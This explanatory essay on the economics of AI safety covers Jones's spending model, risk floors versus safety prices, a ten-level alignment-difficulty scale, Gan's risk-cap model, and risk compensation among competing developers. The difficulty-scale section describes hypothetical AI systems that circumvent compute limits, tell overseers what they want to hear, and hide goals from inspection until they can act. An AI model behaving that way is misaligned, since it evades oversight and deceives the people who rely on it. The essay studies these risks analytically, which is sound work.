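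Such limits depend heavily on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich. With lower risk aversion, the same planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction, and with higher aversion, the planner would accept only about 0.001%. In slides from August 2025, Jones summarized similar results from his earlier work, in which the acceptable risk was 33% under one common assumption about preferences and 2% or less under more cautious ones. Even cautious people might accept a risk of about 25% if AI also cut death rates in half.

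### Jones's estimates

Jones assumes that society will develop AI. To estimate the right level of spending, he starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so comparable spending to reduce it might be justified if it would work.

In his model the cost of spending is not linear, because each further sacrifice of consumption hurts more than the last. The main case has these values:

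- Without any spending, the risk of extinction is 1%.
- The removable share, φ, is 0.5.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which would take the total from 1% to 0.75%.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%. Jones then changes one value at a time. The table's split between the floor and the removable risk follows from his results.

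| Case | Best spending, share of GDP | Risk floor | Removable risk left | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.50% | 0.17% | 0.67% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.80% | 0.13% | 0.93% |
| 80% is removable | 20.8% | 0.20% | 0.19% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.50% | 0.43% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.50% | 0.07% | 0.57% |

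The two-term formula describes these results quite well, even though it assumes a linear cost. When Jones changes φ, the floor accounts for almost all the change in risk. When he changes the effectiveness of spending, the floor stays at 0.5% and only the removable risk left over changes. As the formula predicts, spending rises steadily with φ, but it first rises and then falls as safety gets cheaper.

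The risk ends up at 0.93% both when φ is low and when safety is expensive, but the two cases call for different research. Making safety free would lower the risk to 0.5% in the expensive case, but only to 0.8% in the low-φ case, where only 20% of the risk is removable.

Optimal spending drops sharply when φ is low. It is 5.9% of GDP when φ is 0.2, and Jones's condition for spending nothing already holds when φ is 0.1. That condition also holds if spending is a fifth as effective as in the main case, or if the original risk is a tenth as large.

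Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also drew them at random 10 million times. The original risk varied between 0% and 2%, φ between 0 and 1, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The effectiveness of spending and the time until the risk arrives also varied. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the draws and zero in 33%. When he let the original risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of draws with zero spending fell to 13%.

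The main conclusion of Jones's study, published in 2025 as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, is still that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. That would be more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school. Gilson explains that the cases where no spending is justified are those in which the risk is negligible or efforts to reduce it would be ineffective. *Future-proofing* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column in the Indian newspaper DT Next, describes the second possibility as a high risk "but mitigation is hopeless."

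When the risk is high, the ceiling has to be very low before spending on known methods becomes worthless. In Jones's main case, this happens when the removable part of the risk falls below roughly 0.17 percentage points. If the original risk were 20%, known methods would have to remove less than 1% of it. People who think alignment is very hard usually also think the risk is large, so on Jones's other assumptions they should still want a lot of spending on known methods, even though they should expect most of the risk to remain.

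His results for a low φ also don't show that society should cut research. His x includes research, so a φ of 0.2 means that research cannot help with the other 80%, and 5.9% of GDP is the right total to spend, including on research. If φ instead describes only the methods known today, 5.9% is the right amount to spend on applying them. The value of finding better methods has to be calculated separately, and a low φ leaves more for those methods to achieve.

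### Objections to the estimates

Chevalier, in a comment in the same volume, agrees that society should invest significantly, but the low value per life she draws from asteroid defence would overturn his main result. With that value, his condition for spending nothing is met in his main case, and the price of safety would have to fall by more than half before the first dollar was worth spending. Zero could therefore plausibly be the best level of spending if governments act on the values they have shown in practice.

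She also points out that Jones's benchmarks come from spending that mostly protects the people who pay for it. Those who stayed at home in the pandemic lowered their own risk most, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. A country that prevents extinction protects everyone, so other countries may let it pay. Jones does not say who would spend the money. If each government counts only its own citizens, V is smaller for each of them than for the world, and they leave more removable risk in place.

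Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised a different problem in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, presented at an NBER meeting in July 2025. It is less clear what investment in AI safety would consist of than what people were paying for in the pandemic, and most of the measures experts propose would also affect how AI develops. If so, part of what Jones counts as safety spending is capability restraint, which lowers δ0 and can bring the total risk below the floor. Jones's model also leaves out the decision whether to build AI at all, which matters when the ceiling is low. The floor in his main case is 0.5%, higher than the 0.28% that Growiec and Prettner's fairly cautious planner would accept.

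Lashkari also asks what happens if the decision-maker distrusts all the probabilities and plans only for the worst plausible ones. If only the size of the original risk is in doubt, this is a reason to spend more. But if it is plausible that known methods can't remove any of the risk, then spending on them is wasted in the worst case, so the decision-maker will spend nothing.

The values of φ and α in the main case are assumptions, and we have little evidence to check them against. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, provides a rough comparison for φ. The experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome from misalignment by 2030 at 17% if things continue as they are, and at 9% if organizations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Those efforts would remove about 47% of the risk. Unlimited spending would presumably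 remove more, so the estimates are consistent with a φ of at least 0.47. However, the estimates cover any catastrophic outcome, while Jones's model is about extinction.

The position is worse for α, because nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes, as Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan's model also has no floor on risk. Each equal addition to safety knowledge halves the danger from every later AI system. In the paper's scenario, the most capable system would be about 57 times too dangerous for a limit of roughly 1% a month. Meeting the limit would take 5.8 halvings, or about 17 months of a laboratory's entire computing power. Weaker research would take longer, but enough of it would always succeed. The companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers a smaller effort, in which moving some computing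 power from customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. This model gives no reason to prioritize raising the safety ceiling, because it assumes that there isn't one.

Jones's value for α implies that almost all the removable risk is still there, though he does not discuss this. DT Next cites an estimate from grant databases that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. At the effectiveness Jones assumes, that amounts to a z of about 0.00002. Even spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would raise z only to 0.07, where a given percentage rise in φ is worth just 4% more than the same percentage rise in α. If Jones is right about how expensive safety is, much more spending on known methods would do more good than a small improvement of either kind. The estimate leaves out much of what AI companies spend on their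 own systems, but they would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year to change this result. The stronger case for ceiling research at equal percentage gains requires a z of 3 or more. Anyone who believes that developers have already reached that level must think that safety spending works far better than Jones assumes and has already removed nearly all the risk it can.

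## Does "hard" mean a low ceiling, a high price or too little time?

People who call alignment hard can mean at least three things. One is that no amount of spending on known methods would make a powerful system safe. Another is that the methods would work but cost more than any developer will pay. A third is that they would work at an affordable price, but not before somebody builds a dangerous system. In the risk function, a low ceiling means a small φ and a high price means a small α. A lack of time caps x, however much money a developer has.

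These problems can produce the same risk but need different remedies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each start with a 20% risk of catastrophe. The first has spent enough to reach z = 4, but its methods can remove at most half of the risk. The second has methods that can remove up to 97% of the risk, but it can afford only z = 0.7. The third has the same methods as the second and plenty of money, but will reach only z = 0.7 before its deadline. All three end up with a risk of 10.2%.

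| Change | Low ceiling | High price | Too little time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Twice the budget | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.2% |
| Twice the time | 10.0% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| Perfect methods at the same price and speed | 0.4% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

Perfect methods almost solve the problem for the developer with the low ceiling, but do very little for the one facing a high price or the one short of time. Cheaper safety helps the last developer only if it saves time. Halving the cost of a six-month test doesn't help, but shortening the test to three months does. The price of safety includes time, so a shortage of time is a kind of high price. But a company can raise more money from investors, whereas it can get more time only if it and its rivals delay their dangerous systems.

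### Where existing methods stop working

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a spectrum of how difficult alignment might be, from very easy to impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turns this spectrum into a scale. Each level corresponds to a technique that would be sufficient to align AI powerful enough to transform society, if alignment were that difficult.

| Level | What would be enough |
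|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the system an obviously bad goal |
| 2 | Careful training on people's ratings of its behaviour (reinforcement learning from human feedback) |
| 3 | The same, with AI-generated ratings to cover unusual cases (constitutional AI) |
| 4 | AI tools that help people supervise work they could not check alone (scalable oversight) |
| 5 | Better oversight methods, which already aligned AI systems help to invent |
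| 6 | Oversight that also inspects what happens inside the system |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalize what they learn |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of current AI |
| 10 | Nothing |

In 2023, developers were applying techniques from levels 2 and 3 to their best models, and researchers were working on levels 4 to 6.

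At levels 1 to 3, developers only need to put more effort into existing methods. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, compares the work at these levels to a high-stakes version of ordinary software debugging. Its example is an AI system built to do research on its own, which tried to get around limits on its computing use because its goal was simply to complete research. The system did this openly, and people noticed. Developers can patch such failures one at a time, if they do so consistently and AI doesn't advance too fast for them to keep up. Alignment could still be expensive at these levels, but a developer who spent enough on careful work would succeed.

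From level 4 onwards, training on human ratings fails outright. The scale is based on an assumption from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that a system which understands its situation and earns perfect ratings has probably learned to predict what people will approve of, and not to do what they intended. In the follow-up's example, an assistant called Helper is always accurate on questions that people can check. A user asks it whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, which no human expert can work out. Helper gives the answer its overseers would like to hear, because nobody can penalize it in time. This is a ceiling in the sense used here, because hiring ten times as many raters would not help if none of them could tell that the answer was wrong.

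Scalable oversight could solve Helper's problem by giving the raters tools good enough to check the answer. It fails at level 6, where, in another imagined case, an AI system that schedules work in a factory secretly wants more computing power. The system produces excellent schedules, passes up small chances to cheat, and waits until it is certain of success. However well supervisors could judge its behaviour, they would see only good behaviour, so they would need a way to look inside the system. At level 7 the system also learns to hide from those inspections, but people can still contain and study it.

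Levels 8 to 10 involve what the researcher Nate Soares calls a "sharp left turn", in which a system suddenly becomes much more capable and every earlier method of control fails. Nobody can safely experiment on the stronger system to find better methods. The follow-up concludes that no form of feedback would be enough at these levels, whether based on the system's behaviour or its internal workings. Capability restraint is the only option left at level 10.

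The value of φ implied by the scale can change over time. Nobody could have bought a solution to a level 5 problem in 2023, but price will be the only obstacle once researchers, with help from AI systems, have made scalable oversight work well enough. The scale only ranks the levels by difficulty. The author guessed the ranking and put the biggest jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Inspecting a system's internals might be easier than scalable oversight, even though it would solve more problems.

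A high level on the scale usually means a high price as well as a low ceiling. According to the follow-up, the same progress takes much more work at level 7 than at level 3, partly because researchers cannot yet observe the failures they are trying to prevent and have to study toy models. Checking the result also becomes more expensive. At the low levels, good scores on tests of truthfulness are enough. At the high levels, even long, realistic simulations combined with inspections of the system's internals might give false reassurance. A developer could spend a great deal without finding out whether its methods had reached their limit.

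The difficulty also depends on what people need the AI to do. The follow-up considers tasks that would reduce the overall danger from AI, ranging from better cyber defence to self-replicating nanotechnology. The resources needed for alignment grow slowly if slightly more complex feedback is enough to align a system for a much more powerful task, but quickly if each more powerful task needs disproportionately complex feedback. People who expect the feedback to be complex also tend to think that only very powerful AI would reduce the danger enough. The safety ceiling that matters to them is therefore the one for more capable systems, which may be lower.

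Olah's original comparisons also mix price and ceiling. He compares the easy case to building a steam engine and the hardest cases to settling P versus NP, a question in the theory of computation that has gone unsolved for decades. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compares alignment to the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. But he thought the evidence had not ruled out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme. The Moon landings needed an enormous budget and a lot of new engineering, but no new physics. Somebody who compares alignment to Apollo may therefore be worried mainly about the price, rather than about a missing idea, which is the worry behind the comparison to P versus NP.

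### A missing solution and a high tax

Owen Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions plot the total investment in safety that a technology needs at each level of capability, so one graph can show both a missing idea and a need for continuing effort. For a problem that people solve once, the line rises until somebody finds the solution and then levels off. Fire-resistant building materials are an example, because they also work in buildings much larger than those they were designed for. For a problem that needs continuing effort, such as computer security, the line keeps rising because each new kind of system gives attackers new ways in.

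Most real problems can be partly solved once but still require continuing effort or resources. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of sending messages over noisy channels, but every message still has to carry extra data. Computer security work never ends, though many individual flaws can be fixed completely.

The safety tax at each level of capability is the required safety investment divided by the investment in capability. Cotton-Barratt expects this tax to rise to a peak and later settle at a long-run level. The peak comes while people still have to work out how to make the technology safe. In the long run, they have nothing important left to discover and invest only in applying what they know.

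The peak height of the safety tax probably matters most. If safety never needs more than 0.1% of the investment in capability, that should be fairly easy to pay. If it briefly needs a thousand times as much, people would need extraordinary cooperation. A sudden peak is harder to prepare for than a gradual one, and a long one is harder to sustain. The long-run tax matters because competitors have plenty of time to undercut anyone who pays it.

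For AI, he guesses that the peak will come with mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. Weaker systems have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. By the time much stronger systems arrive, people and AI may have worked out a general theory of how to align them. In between, AI might speed up capability research much more than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure.

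This tax includes the cost of research, which the alignment tax leaves out, so a missing solution can look like a tall peak on the graph. But a peak's height implies that a specific investment would be enough, and nobody knows that amount for a missing solution. The graph can also have a separate line for each level of acceptable risk. If known methods can't reduce risk below some floor, the line for any stricter standard goes off the top of the graph until someone discovers a better method.

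A developer that spends half of what an expensive but working method requires gets some of the safety, while money spent on a method that cannot work may only make a system look safe. *Ten Levels* warns that training on human ratings makes a model seem aligned and also makes it more useful, so if such training is not enough, improving it may hide the problem while speeding up AI development. A discovery also needs to be made only once for everyone to use it, but each developer has to spend money applying a method to each new system.

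Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that alignment is hard because we don't have the solution yet. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is too difficult "using the techniques we actually have", but not impossible in principle. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the history of a basic component of neural networks. For decades, most researchers used a complicated function that worked badly in large networks, because they hadn't discovered that a simpler one, which just replaces negative numbers with zero, worked much better.

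Yudkowsky would count it as success if a powerful AI performed a task capable of preventing others from building unaligned AI, with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks that anyone who could get that far could probably bring the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. In terms of the risk function, he believes that δ0 is close to 100%, that φ is close to zero for existing methods, and that α would be high for methods that worked. If he is right, making existing methods cheaper achieves almost nothing, even by his lenient standard, and the price of methods that worked would hardly be a problem. Jones's main case is close to the opposite, because known methods can remove half the risk but at an enormous price.

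Time also matters in Yudkowsky's argument, but mainly as a limit on research. He expects that if one project can build a system able to destroy the world, several others will be able to do so within two years. He says that people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. A later deadline would give researchers more years but no retries, because a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. This limits what testing can achieve, however much is spent on safety.

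### When a price acts as a ceiling

The main objection to putting the ceiling first is that nobody has an unlimited budget. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20% and the acceptable level is 1%, a developer with φ = 0.97 needs effective spending of about z = 3.9 to reach that level. If it can afford only z = 2, its risk is 3.2%. Halving the price lets it reach z = 4 on the same budget, which lowers the risk to 0.96%. Perfect methods at the old price would still leave a risk of 2.7%, so this developer can't reach the acceptable level on its budget unless safety gets cheaper.

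We could call the highest level of safety a developer can afford its practical ceiling. Here the developer's methods could remove 97% of the original risk, but it can afford to remove only 84%. If everyone who might build dangerous AI has a similar budget, none of them will remove more than 84%, and it makes little difference to the people at risk that a richer developer could remove more.

The objection is correct, but it changes what "ceiling" means. The argument that price cuts cannot produce an acceptable outcome depends on a ceiling that price cuts do not raise. A practical ceiling set by finite budgets cannot support that argument, because cheaper safety raises it. In this example, halving the price raises it from 84% to 95%.

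A low ceiling and a high price are hard to tell apart when known methods can only just meet the standard. The developer that can afford z = 2 would need methods about 3.4 times cheaper if φ were 0.951, but no price cut would be enough if φ were 0.95. Nobody can measure the removable share to a tenth of a percentage point, so the developer would not know which problem it had. Raising φ even slightly would help in both cases.

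Estimates of AI risk often combine budgets with ceilings. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent it, and at 7% under the most ambitious of several plans. On these figures, a very large effort could avoid about 90% of the risk. This doesn't mean that φ is 0.9 for known methods, because more time would also let researchers find new ones. But the figures suggest that someone can expect a high risk mainly because they expect too little effort.

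In the companion paper by Gan, risk falls from 75% to only 51% because a regulator limits how much service customers can lose. While AI advances to the top expert level, they can lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive, or about two months' worth. The 51% can be mistaken for the lowest risk the safety technology can achieve, but with the same technology, a policy that gave customers no services for two and a half years would leave a risk of 2%.

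Governments can sometimes make developers use safer methods that they would otherwise reject as too inefficient. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests a legal limit on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1% a month, with independent assessors estimating the risk. Companies would then have a reason to use methods that were safer but ten times less efficient. Such a law can get companies to accept the inefficiency without any new research if the safer methods already exist, but if they don't, it can only stop the companies from going ahead.

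### A cap on risk and a deadline

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out what happens when a regulator limits both risk and delay. He calls the legal limit on risk a "risk ceiling". It corresponds to the acceptable risk, δ*, so the rest of this section calls it a cap to avoid confusion with the safety ceiling.

The model follows an AI laboratory from the point at which AI can fully automate software engineering to the point at which it outperforms the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research on capability and research on safety. The danger at any moment is a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet:

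λ = [h(F) + k(F)·F′]·e^(−S)

- F is the capability of the laboratory's best system, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and F′ is how fast it is rising.
- h(F) is the hazard of running a system with that capability for a month.
- k(F) is the hazard of each further step in capability, which comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, halves both kinds of hazard.

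The regulator caps the combined hazard from three companies at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each. It also sets a deadline, because a rival country could otherwise take the lead. No stage of development may come more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so the laboratory has at most 30 months in total.

Gan finds the minimum time for safety research in four steps.

1. Without any safety research, the most capable system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from running. At that rate a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. This is the 57-fold gap mentioned earlier, which takes about 5.8 halvings to close.
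2. With its usual 5% of computing power, safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard each month. Using all the computing power multiplies that share by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. Each halving then takes 2.9 months.
3. The necessary halvings therefore take at least 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months. Safety research can be less productive than the model assumes, but only down to 17.2/30, or about 0.57 of the assumed value.

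If productivity is below 0.57, no plan can satisfy both the cap and the deadline. At half the assumed productivity, for example, the halvings would take more than 34 months. A bigger computing budget would not help, because learning in the model depends on the share of computing power used for safety, not the amount. The laboratory needs more productive research or more time.

A productivity of 0.57 may still not be enough, because the calculation uses all the computing power for safety and leaves none to build the more capable systems. Gan therefore also tests a plan that could work, in which the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it then needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to follow the original path of development, and can use the rest for safety.

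This plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At that productivity, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development in the main scenario. Customers receive no services until month 30. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value, Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work.

The plan depends on early safety research remaining useful for later systems. If half the knowledge became obsolete as capability rose, the plan would work only if research were more productive than it is in the model. A sharp left turn, as at levels 8 to 10 of the difficulty scale, would be much worse, because almost nothing learned from the early systems would carry over. Spending the first year on safety would then delay the dangerous system without making it much safer.

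The numbers in the scenario come from people's judgments, not measurements. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% risk and the 18 months "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. It also guessed that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to reduce the risk that much. The result is 8.3% a month, and the minimum of 0.57 is a fraction of that unobserved rate.

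Gan repeats the calculation with initial risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the minimum productivity does not change. But Gan also lowers the cap in proportion to the risk. If the cap stayed the same, a less dangerous technology would need fewer halvings and could meet the deadline with weaker research.

Since the model has no risk floor, the laboratory can meet the cap if it has enough time and computing power. Safety research here includes finding new methods, and a given share of computing power is assumed to produce them at a steady rate. The model therefore describes the case in which "hard" means too slow, and excludes the case in which safety is hard because a necessary idea is missing.

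Suppose we add a floor to the formula, so that 1% of the hazard of running the final system remains however much safety research is done. The minimum time for the research would rise from 17.2 months to 20.8, and the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.69. If the floor were 2%, it alone would be about 0.056 a month, which is above the cap of 0.0492. Neither more productive research nor a later deadline could then bring the hazard under the cap, so the regulator would have to accept more risk or stop the laboratory from building the final system.

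## How does competition between developers change the comparison?

The comparison so far has assumed a single decision-maker who weighs the whole loss from a catastrophe against the cost of preventing it. Real developers have rivals and bear only part of the loss, so the cost of safety matters more. They can also respond to any kind of safety progress by building more dangerous systems, so neither cheaper methods nor a higher ceiling is sure to reduce risk.

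### When each developer counts only part of the loss

A single decision-maker who chooses how much to spend ends up with a total risk of (1 − φ)δ0 + 1/(αV), where V is the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose instead that N developers share the loss equally. Each pays for its own safety measures but counts only V/N of the loss, because the rest falls on its rivals. The risk from its system is then

(1 − φ)δ0 + N/(αV)

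The risk floor is unchanged, but the removable risk that a developer leaves in place grows in proportion to the number of developers. The table shows the risk from one developer's system, with capability held fixed, in an earlier invented example where δ0 is 20%, α is 1 and V is 100.

| Case | 1 developer | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known methods, φ = 0.5 | 11% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
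| Half price | 10.5% | 12.5% | 15% | 20% |
| Higher ceiling, φ = 0.97 | 1.6% | 5.6% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Both changes | 1.1% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 10.6% |

In this simple setting, competition between developers strengthens the case for cheaper safety but doesn't change the value of a higher ceiling. Halving the price of safety removes half a percentage point of risk with one developer and 5 points with ten, while raising the ceiling removes 9.4 points in both cases.

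This stops being true in a very crowded industry. With 20 developers, each takes so little of the loss into account that even the first unit of safety spending isn't worth its cost. Neither halving the price of safety nor raising the ceiling is enough to change that alone, but doing both cuts the risk almost in half.

A government could get a similar benefit, without any research, by making every developer legally liable for the whole loss. Each would then spend as much on safety as a single decision-maker would, and the risk from its system would fall to the level in the first column.

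### A developer that can choose a more powerful system

Risk compensation means taking more risk because safety has improved. It is also called the Peltzman effect, after a 1975 study that concluded drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. An AI company might do the same by releasing a more capable model once better training has made its models more reliable.

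This can happen even if the company has no rivals. Suppose outside researchers do an amount S of safety work, and the company then chooses how capable a system to build. Capability, C, is measured by what the company gains if nothing goes wrong. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so a more capable system is more dangerous, and twice as much safety work allows twice the capability at the same risk. The company gives a catastrophe a value of zero and a world without the system a value of k. It chooses C to maximize

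(C + k)·e^(−C/S)

The best choice is C = S − k, or no system at all if S is less than k. When the company does build, the chance of survival is e^(k/S − 1). What more safety work does to that chance depends on k:

- **If k is zero,** the company thinks a world without its AI would be as bad as a catastrophe. The chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does, because the company adds just enough capability to cancel the improvement.
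- **If k is positive,** the company would rather have no AI than a catastrophe, which is probably the usual case. It builds nothing while safety is poor, so survival starts at 100%. As safety improves, the company starts building and survival falls towards 37%.
- **If k is negative,** the company thinks a world without its AI would be worse than a catastrophe. It takes enormous risks when safety is poor, and more safety work raises survival towards 37%.

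Safety work backfires when k is positive because it reduces the risk that comes with added capability. The company could keep the same system at lower risk, but it gains more by building a stronger one. That choice is good by the company's own standards, but other people face the extra danger whether or not they share the gains.

The result changes if extra capability eventually stops being useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 1 and the company has no use for capability above 3.

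| Safety work, S | Capability the company chooses | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% |

The chance of survival now follows a U-shape, falling while the company is still adding capability and rising after it reaches the limit. Aviation probably went through both stages. If aircraft were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Millions of people started flying because aircraft improved. After that, further improvements made each flight much safer, since flying recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes.

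The model makes risk compensation look stronger than it usually is. It assumes that the company sees the safety work and responds fully and at once, but real companies take time to build stronger systems, and the risk is lower in the meantime. Researchers who measure risk compensation in other fields usually find that safety measures still do some good. The effect also occurs only if a company is holding back out of fear of a catastrophe, because a company that already builds the strongest system it can is unable to build a stronger one when safety improves.

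Overestimating how much safety work has been done can lower the chance of survival. If k is zero and the company believes people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it builds a system twice as capable, and that chance falls from 37% to 14%.

### Rivals who would otherwise pull ahead

A company with competitors has another reason to use safety improvements to gain capability, because a rival may do so first. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model of this problem. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company and government about it. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

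The model represents each company's options as a curve showing the best performance it can get at each level of safety. The breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. But the company can move along the new curve to a riskier system that performs better, giving it a better chance of beating its rivals. If all the companies do this, competition can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

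Companies at the performance boundary, however, where more performance would be prohibitively expensive, can't turn better safety into a stronger system, so every safety improvement reduces risk. Companies that care about safety stay well short of the boundary, so small reductions in the cost of alignment may only encourage them to build more ambitious systems. Total safety starts to rise once the cost has fallen far enough for these companies to reach the boundary. Safety research may therefore help most when companies give little weight to safety.

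A breakthrough can increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely in practice. It would happen only if the improvement worked at every level of performance and the winner of the race were determined in one particular way in the model.

Risk rises more easily in the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe. Two states race to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon, and each learns more over time. At any moment, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

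In one of the paper's examples, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster that harms both states. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state uses it. Between 17% and 20%, they use it only if they are level in the race. Below 17%, they use it throughout. When researchers reduce the danger from just above either threshold to just below it, the states use that version more, and the overall chance of disaster jumps. Below 17%, their use cannot increase further, so more safety improvements reduce the overall risk.

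More hostile states already use their most powerful weapons at higher levels of danger, so safety research starts to help them sooner. When the model has more than one equilibrium (an outcome in which neither side would gain by changing its plan alone), these results are for the one with the lowest risk. Real rivals might end up in a worse one.

### Cheaper computing power

Lower costs don't always apply to safety alone. If computing power gets cheaper, developers can do more safety work, but they can also build stronger systems. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when the effect on safety dominates. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

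p = B·Xp^b

s = A·Xs^a·p^(−θ)

- Xp and Xs are the amounts of computing power the developer uses for performance and for safety.
- p is performance. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance.
- s gives the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. If s is 4, the odds are four to one, or 80%.
- a and b measure how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance. (Jensen and colleagues write them as α and β, but this α is not the effect of safety spending in the risk function.)
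- θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe.
- A and B are constants.

Suppose a developer doubles the computing power it uses for safety work and for making its system stronger. The extra safety work multiplies s by 2^a and the stronger system multiplies it by 2^(−θb), so s changes by a factor of 2^(a − θb). If a and b are both 0.5, the odds of safety improve by 19% when θ is 0.5 and worsen by 29% when θ is 2. In the second case, the developer would have to shift a larger share of its computing power to safety to keep the odds from falling.

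For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power raises safety if θ is less than a/b and lowers it if θ is greater. They have not proved this rule. They could not solve the model exactly, so they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of parameter values and checked that the rule held.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can also bring the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 100%. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can win while staying safe. This near-perfect safety depends on the model having no risk floor. Smaller subsidies can instead make the race more dangerous.

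The number of competitors can also determine whether extra resources help. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed.

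Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are fewer than a critical number of firms, but above that number it raises the risk of catastrophe, and firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit a firm anyway, so the firm may as well try to win.

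### Does a higher ceiling escape risk compensation?

It might seem that risk compensation is a problem only for cheaper safety, and that a higher ceiling must leave people better off. We can check this by putting the risk function into the model of one company that chooses its capability. Safety spending leaves a fraction m of the danger that each unit of capability would otherwise create:

m = (1 − φ) + φe^(−z)

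The chance of survival is e^(−mC), so 1/m corresponds to S. Both kinds of progress reduce m, and the company responds to a lower m in the same way whichever kind of research produced it.

The next table uses the values of φ and z from the earlier example where both changes were needed. As before, k is 1 and the greatest useful capability is 3. The numbers are invented.

| Case | Capability chosen | Risk if capability had stayed at 0.46 | Risk after the company responds |
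|---|---|---|---|
| Known methods (φ = 0.5, z = 1) | 0.46 | 27% | 27% |
| Four times cheaper (φ = 0.5, z = 4) | 0.96 | 21% | 39% |
| Higher ceiling (φ = 0.97, z = 1) | 1.59 | 16% | 46% |
| Both changes (φ = 0.97, z = 4) | 3 | 2% | 13% |

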